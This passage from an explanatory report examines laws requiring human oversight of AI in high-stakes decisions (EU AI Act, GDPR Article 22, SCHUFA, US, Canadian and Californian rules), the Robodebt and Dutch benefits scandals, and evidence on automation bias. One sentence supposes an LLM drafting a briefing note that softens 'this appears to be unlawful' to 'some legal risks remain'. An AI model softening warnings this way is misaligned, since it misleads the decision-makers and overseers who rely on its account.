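The rules also apply only to the people who write reviews. Authors could follow every rule, report an I² of 70% and describe the patients living alone in detail, and the finance director could still paste the review into a chatbot and ask for the main finding. Authors can make him less likely to miss the conflict by stating it in the same sentence as the result: "Home rehabilitation helped people who lived with someone, but people who lived alone did worse."

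## Rules for AI in high-stakes decisions, and whether human oversight works

Lawmakers who worry about automated decisions usually require human oversight, meaning that a person must be able to understand, check and overrule an AI system's output. Oversight is attractive because a person can notice that a case is unusual, somebody is responsible for the result, and anyone who loses out has someone to complain to. The organisation can also keep using the system.

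Automation bias is the main problem with this answer. Giving an official the legal power to overrule a system doesn't ensure that she will notice when she should. In the trials described earlier, people who were free to reject wrong advice often followed it, even after training.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, names automation bias. It covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes tools for recruitment and credit scoring. The company that develops such a system (the provider) must design it so that the people who oversee it can:

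- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely

The duty about automation bias is weaker than it looks, because it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that their automated monitor could be wrong, but still mostly followed its wrong instructions. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether requiring awareness is enough, and argue that the Act puts too much of the burden on providers, since the bias depends partly on where and how people use a system.

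Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system (the deployer) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. These duties may do more good than a warning, since an overseer without authority can't stop a decision. But Article 26 doesn't limit how many cases one person may oversee or require the deployer to measure how many errors that person catches.

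Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already in use on those dates is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Public authorities don't get that exemption, but they and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

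The Omnibus also relaxed the Act's training rule. Organisations must still take steps to help their staff understand AI, but they needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Official technical standards could eventually define good oversight, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard as published, and it concerns quality management.

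### Which decisions count as high-risk

Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, and a provider can't take a system off it simply by requiring a person to approve its output. The provider can claim an exemption for a narrow task, such as preparing material for a human assessment, unless the system profiles people. The guidelines are not final. The Commission took comments until 23 June 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

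Board strategy, policy drafting and research synthesis are not on the list, so they usually fall outside the high-risk rules. Most of the listed uses concern decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job, a university place or a benefit. The rules treat decisions about organisations differently, even on similar subjects. In the Commission's example, a system that assesses whether companies can repay loans is not high-risk, provided it isn't meant to evaluate anyone's personal finances.

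An AI system that advised the committee on closing the rehabilitation clinic would probably not be high-risk, even though the closure would lengthen the journeys of 300 patients. If the organisation then used AI to choose which of the clinic's staff to dismiss, or which patients qualified for treatment at home, that system probably would be high-risk. The high-risk rules could therefore apply to one item on the committee's agenda and not to the next.

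Chatbots are harder to classify because the classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot may not intend anyone to rank job applicants with it. Under Article 25, an organisation that uses it that way could take on the provider's duties. A manager who pastes ten CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best three may not realise this could happen.

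There is a reasonable case for leaving strategy and drafting out. Boards would otherwise face a compliance exercise whenever a director asked for an AI summary, and nobody could say what error rate is acceptable when there is no right answer. But this means the Act regulates AI used to reject one applicant more closely than AI used to advise on a policy that affects everyone who might apply.

### When a score becomes a decision

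Data protection law takes another approach. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises, or the person has explicitly agreed to. The word "solely" seems to let organisations avoid the rule easily by having an employee approve whatever the computer produced.

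*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, made that harder. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

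Without that ruling, the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that the bank was responsible for the refusal. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't invoke it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions*. Michalsons, a law firm, notes that the court left a German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

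Under the judgment, how people use a score matters more than whose name is on the decision. If a recruitment tool gives 100 applicants a low rating and a manager rejects 98 of them, the rating may count as the decision even though she signed it. Her high rate of agreement shows that the applicants' outcomes depended on the tool, but it doesn't prove that she was careless, because she would also agree often with a tool that was usually right. The judgment gives no percentage at which relying on a score becomes drawing strongly on it, so a manager who departs from the rating in 20 cases out of 100 can't be sure whether the rating counts as the decision.

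Article 22 may still change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed loosening it as part of a wider revision of the GDPR. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights campaign group EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped that change. EDRi says negotiations on the wider revision were continuing in July 2026.

### Rules in North America

The United States, Canada and California use different tests of when AI has enough influence to need regulating:

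| Rule | When it applies | What people must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Listed high-risk uses, even with a person involved | Oversee the system, with power to overrule it | From December 2027 for most listed uses |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions based solely on automation, including scores on which others draw strongly | Avoid such decisions unless an exception applies | In force; revision under negotiation |
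| US federal memo M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Test and monitor the system, train overseers, offer appeals | Issued April 2025; agencies had a year to comply |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A system assists or replaces an official's judgement in an administrative decision | Make the final decision themselves at the two higher levels of impact | In force since 2019, with later amendments |
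| California's SB 947 | An employer relies primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss someone | Corroborate the system's output | From 1 July 2027 |

The American memo comes from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the White House. It binds the agencies but not private companies, and a senior official can waive its requirements in writing. It covers effects on civil rights, safety and access to public services, among other things. Whether it covers a safety regulation drafted with AI is arguable, because the regulation could have large effects, but officials decide later whether to adopt the draft.

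Canada's definition is broader because it includes systems that only assist an official. Departments answer a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels. At the lower two, the system may decide without direct human involvement. The questionnaire also asks whether the department will log when people override the system. But the directive applies to administrative decisions, such as whether someone gets a permit, so it doesn't cover advice to a minister on what the permit rules should be.

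Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on 30 September 2026. He had vetoed a broader bill the year before, calling its restrictions "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The new law does not cover hiring or promotion. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone, and an employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the result.

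That person may use either the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that flags an employee as a chronic absentee when her file shows that she is on protected leave. A reviewer who checked only the timecards would see that she was absent and corroborate the wrong conclusion, while one who opened her file would find the mistake.

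The law doesn't define "primarily", and an employer could avoid the duty by claiming the system was just one factor among several. Organisations could make the same argument under the SCHUFA test and the American memo. If an employer keeps records of how often managers depart from the system, those records would be better evidence than its description of the process.

### Objections inside Robodebt and the Dutch benefits office

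Two scandals show what can happen to people inside an institution who object to an automated system. Both predate LLM-style AI advice, and one involved simple arithmetic while the other involved a statistical model.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses his job, claims benefits and correctly reports that he is earning nothing. His annual income is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. He would therefore appear to have hidden A$1,000 of income in each fortnight on benefits, and he would have to find old payslips to prove otherwise. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

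The scheme had critics inside government. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry that reported in 2023, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to ministers the next year nevertheless indicated that no change to the law was needed. In 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, told her superiors that the scheme was raising debts that people did not owe. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled against the method in individual cases, but the government did not appeal, so no higher court issued a public ruling that would bind it. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that the method was unlawful, and the department never asked the firm to finish it.

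These objections were in writing, and some came from people whose job was to raise them. But nobody with the power to stop the scheme had to answer them. Officials could treat each one as a draft, a misunderstanding or a ruling about one person. The government did not stop using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, when it faced a case in the Federal Court.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and often demanded the full benefit back because of a small mistake. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for risk, and a foreign nationality could raise the score. An official reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, found that the official was not told why the model had given an application a high score. The official therefore could not tell whether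 the cause was a missing signature or the applicant's nationality.

Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote in a memo in 2017 that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. The memo did not concern the risk model. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. The courts had upheld the harsh repayment rule for years, which made it easier for managers to dismiss a colleague's objection that it was unjust. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

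In both countries, anyone who later read the files could see the disagreement, but it was hidden from many of the people affected and sometimes from ministers. An LLM could make such objections easier to find by searching a department's files for legal warnings. When used to write a briefing note, it could also weaken "this appears to be unlawful" to "some legal risks remain".

### Evidence on human overseers

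Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and criticises them on two grounds. First, people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies require, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. Second, the policies can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can defend a system it would otherwise struggle to justify by pointing to the person who checks it, and when something goes wrong, that person takes the blame for a fault they had little chance of finding.

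Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency went ahead. He doesn't conclude that governments should remove people and let the systems decide. His proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, but it would be slow, and an agency could test its overseers under easier conditions than they would face in practice.

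Some of the best evidence for his first criticism comes from the European Commission's own Joint Research Centre. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending choices with recommendations from an AI system. Some had a system that discriminated, and others had one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the first. Choices made with the fair system were less biased by gender, but the professionals' own biases still affected them.

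These results are not surprising, because an overseer who sees one application at a time is badly placed to catch discrimination, however conscientious she is. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are equally qualified, and a system recommends 60 of the men and 45 of the women. Each of the 55 rejected women looks much like one of the 40 rejected men, and there is probably a plausible reason for every rejection. The discrimination shows only when someone compares the recommendation rates for men and women across all 200 applications.

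In interviews after the experiment, participants also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to override the system. The choices were hypothetical, so participants may have taken less care than they would at work. But they were recruiters and lenders doing a familiar task, which makes the experiment more relevant to the AI Act than most experiments with online volunteers.

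There is also evidence that oversight can work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate see a risk score for each one. A technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff, who had not been told about the fault, were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

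The researchers analysed past decisions at one agency and did not assign faulty scores at random, so other differences between the cases could explain part of the result. Still, these were real decisions with serious consequences. Staff could check the score against the caller's account and the family's records. The Dutch reviewers were in a much worse position because they didn't know what had raised a score.

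*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that fit these cases fairly well. An overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to do the job properly, and the right intentions. The lawyers who warned about Robodebt had the information but no power to stop it. Some of the recruiters and lenders could change the outcome but put their employer's interests first. Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing another, so a law that concentrates on the power to override may achieve little.

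Regulators will have to decide how to check human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025), a position paper, describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that test whether oversight works. A checklist would be cheap, but the Dutch benefits office could easily have passed one, since a person did review its high-risk applications.

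### Comparing the designs

An organisation can give people a check on AI in several ways, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Design | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Individual sign-off | One person approves or rejects the output | Weak when the person lacks time or other information; better in Allegheny County |
| Second reviewer | Two people check the output | Two-person crews in flight simulators caught no more errors than individuals |
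| Recorded dissent | The organisation keeps written objections | No trial; written objections failed to stop Robodebt |
| Audit of overrides | Someone checks which advice people accepted and rejected | Can expose poor oversight; little evidence on whether it improves it |
| Ban | Nobody uses AI for the purpose | Doesn't depend on an overseer's attention, but does depend on enforcement |

Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two work separately, as screeners do in a systematic review. A second reviewer who sees the first one's approval and always defers to it adds no further check. When a system identifies people at a distance, for instance through facial recognition in a street, the AI Act requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

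Override rates are cheap to collect but easy to misread. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice on 1,000 cases and is wrong in 50. Two people each review all the cases, and each overrides the system 50 times:

| Reviewer | Wrong advice corrected | Right advice overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Reviewer A | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| Reviewer B | 45 | 5 | 10 |

Both reviewers override the system in 5% of cases, which matches its error rate and would look healthy in a report. But Reviewer A makes the results worse than no oversight would, while Reviewer B removes four-fifths of the errors. An override rate near zero over thousands of cases is a good reason to investigate, but a higher rate is very little evidence that oversight works.

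To run a useful audit, an organisation therefore needs to know which advice was right. An independent expert could decide a random sample of cases again, including cases where the reviewer accepted the system's advice, without seeing that advice. The organisation could also plant known errors and count how many of them reviewers catch, as long as it removes the errors before they affect anyone. Airport security does something similar, with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. As in Cochrane's tests of screening tools, a sample of only 20 would leave the result very uncertain.

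Banning a system removes the need for a vigilant overseer. The AI Act prohibits nine practices, including social scoring and inferring employees' emotions at work. California's ban on relying "solely" on automation to dismiss someone is much weaker, since an employer can comply by adding a person to the decision, and the protection then depends on what that person does. Robodebt is also a warning about enforcement, because its method was already unlawful and was still used for years.

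Some of these designs suit the decisions that the laws leave out. A team that sorts 50,000 consultation responses or screens 5,000 abstracts makes enough similar decisions to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. A board can't calculate an override rate from a single decision to close a clinic, but it can ask someone to check the repair figure separately and require an answer to any recorded dissent. If the medical director objects that patients will have no bus, the minutes could name the person who must reply in writing before the closure takes effect, and a copy could go to an auditor who doesn't report to the chief executive. Nobody has tested whether this improves decisions, but it would at least have made it harder to shelve the advice on Robodebt as a draft.
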